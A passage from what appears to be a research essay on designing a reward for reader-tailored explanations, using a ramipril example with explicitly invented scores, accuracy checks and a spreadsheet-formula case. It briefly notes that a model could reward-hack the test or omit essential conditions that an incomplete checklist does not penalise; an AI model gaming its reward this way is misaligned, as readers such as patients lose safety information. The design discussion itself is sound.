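$$R_u(y) = \begin{cases} C_u(y) - \lambda\,T_u(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is accurate and keeps every essential condition} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $u$ is the intended reader. $C_u$ is the share of test questions that this reader gets right after reading the answer, $T_u$ is the reading time in seconds, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per second. The test should include new cases and questions hidden from the model, to limit reward hacking.

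Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01. The table uses invented scores for the three earlier ramipril answers and a longer one that explains dehydration with examples.

| Answer | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, omits what to do when ill | −1 | −1 |
| Compressed ("doctor-gated tablet pause") | 95% in 8 s: **0.87** | 50% in 20 s: 0.30 |
| Plain | 95% in 15 s: 0.80 | 85% in 18 s: **0.67** |
| Longer, with examples | 95% in 40 s: 0.55 | 95% in 50 s: 0.45 |

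The compressed answer is the best one for the nurse but the worst accurate one for the patient. If the time penalty $\lambda$ falls to 0.001, the longer answer becomes the patient's best, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.83 for the plain one, while the nurse's best answer stays the same. At the original penalty, any accurate answer that takes less than 100 seconds to read scores higher than an inaccurate one, however well readers do on the test.

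Someone has to decide which conditions are essential. If the list includes every warning in a medicine's leaflet, the model will have to write something like GPT-3.5's thousand-word summaries. If the list is too short, the model can leave out the missing conditions without penalty. A strict requirement can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. When training compares 16 answers with their average and all 16 omit the advice about illness, they all score −1, so none scores above the average. The developer might first have to train the model to imitate answers that include the advice.

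The accuracy check must also work on individual answers. When Joseph and colleagues compared automatic measures with the medical students' ratings, the best measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.47 across individual summaries. Newer models seem to be better at checking single claims. In Chan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims. But checking every claim in the confident ramipril answer would not reveal that the advice about vomiting is missing, so the answer also needs a separate check against the list of essential conditions.

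An answer can pass an accuracy check and still be hard to read. Kafle et al. (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, cite research in which models explained a respiratory condition at a twelfth- to fourteenth-grade level even when asked to simplify. They propose checking each draft with automatic measures as a separate step.

### Users who want a result

Some users don't want to learn anything. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula to total last month's invoices may never need to write one, and a paragraph about how it works takes time to read. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) notes that explanations can do harm when they are more complicated than the task. In its exploratory results, language models' explanations gave people no advantage over learning on their own, even though automated judges rated the explanations highly. Short explanations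 by experts did help people who started with higher scores.

But a user who understands nothing about the formula may not notice when it is wrong. Suppose it skips invoices whose amounts the spreadsheet has stored as text, and returns £2,100 instead of £4,000. A user who knows roughly what the business earns will see the problem. Anyone else will need an instruction they can follow without knowing how the formula works, such as "Check that the number of invoices counted matches the number in your list".

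For users like this, a developer could keep the same reward and change the test. The tester would give users a mix of correct results and results with planted errors, and count how many errors they catch without rejecting correct results, instead of asking them questions about the formula. The penalty for reading time would then favour an explanation that gives one useful check over one that teaches spreadsheets.

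How much a user needs to understand depends largely on whether they would notice a mistake, and how much harm it would do before they did. A cook who gets a bad conversion from cups to grams will usually see that the batter is too thin. A patient on ramipril may notice nothing wrong after taking a tablet while dehydrated. The patient doesn't need to know how the kidneys work, but does need to know when to ring the doctor and why, because a short answer can't list every cause of dehydration.
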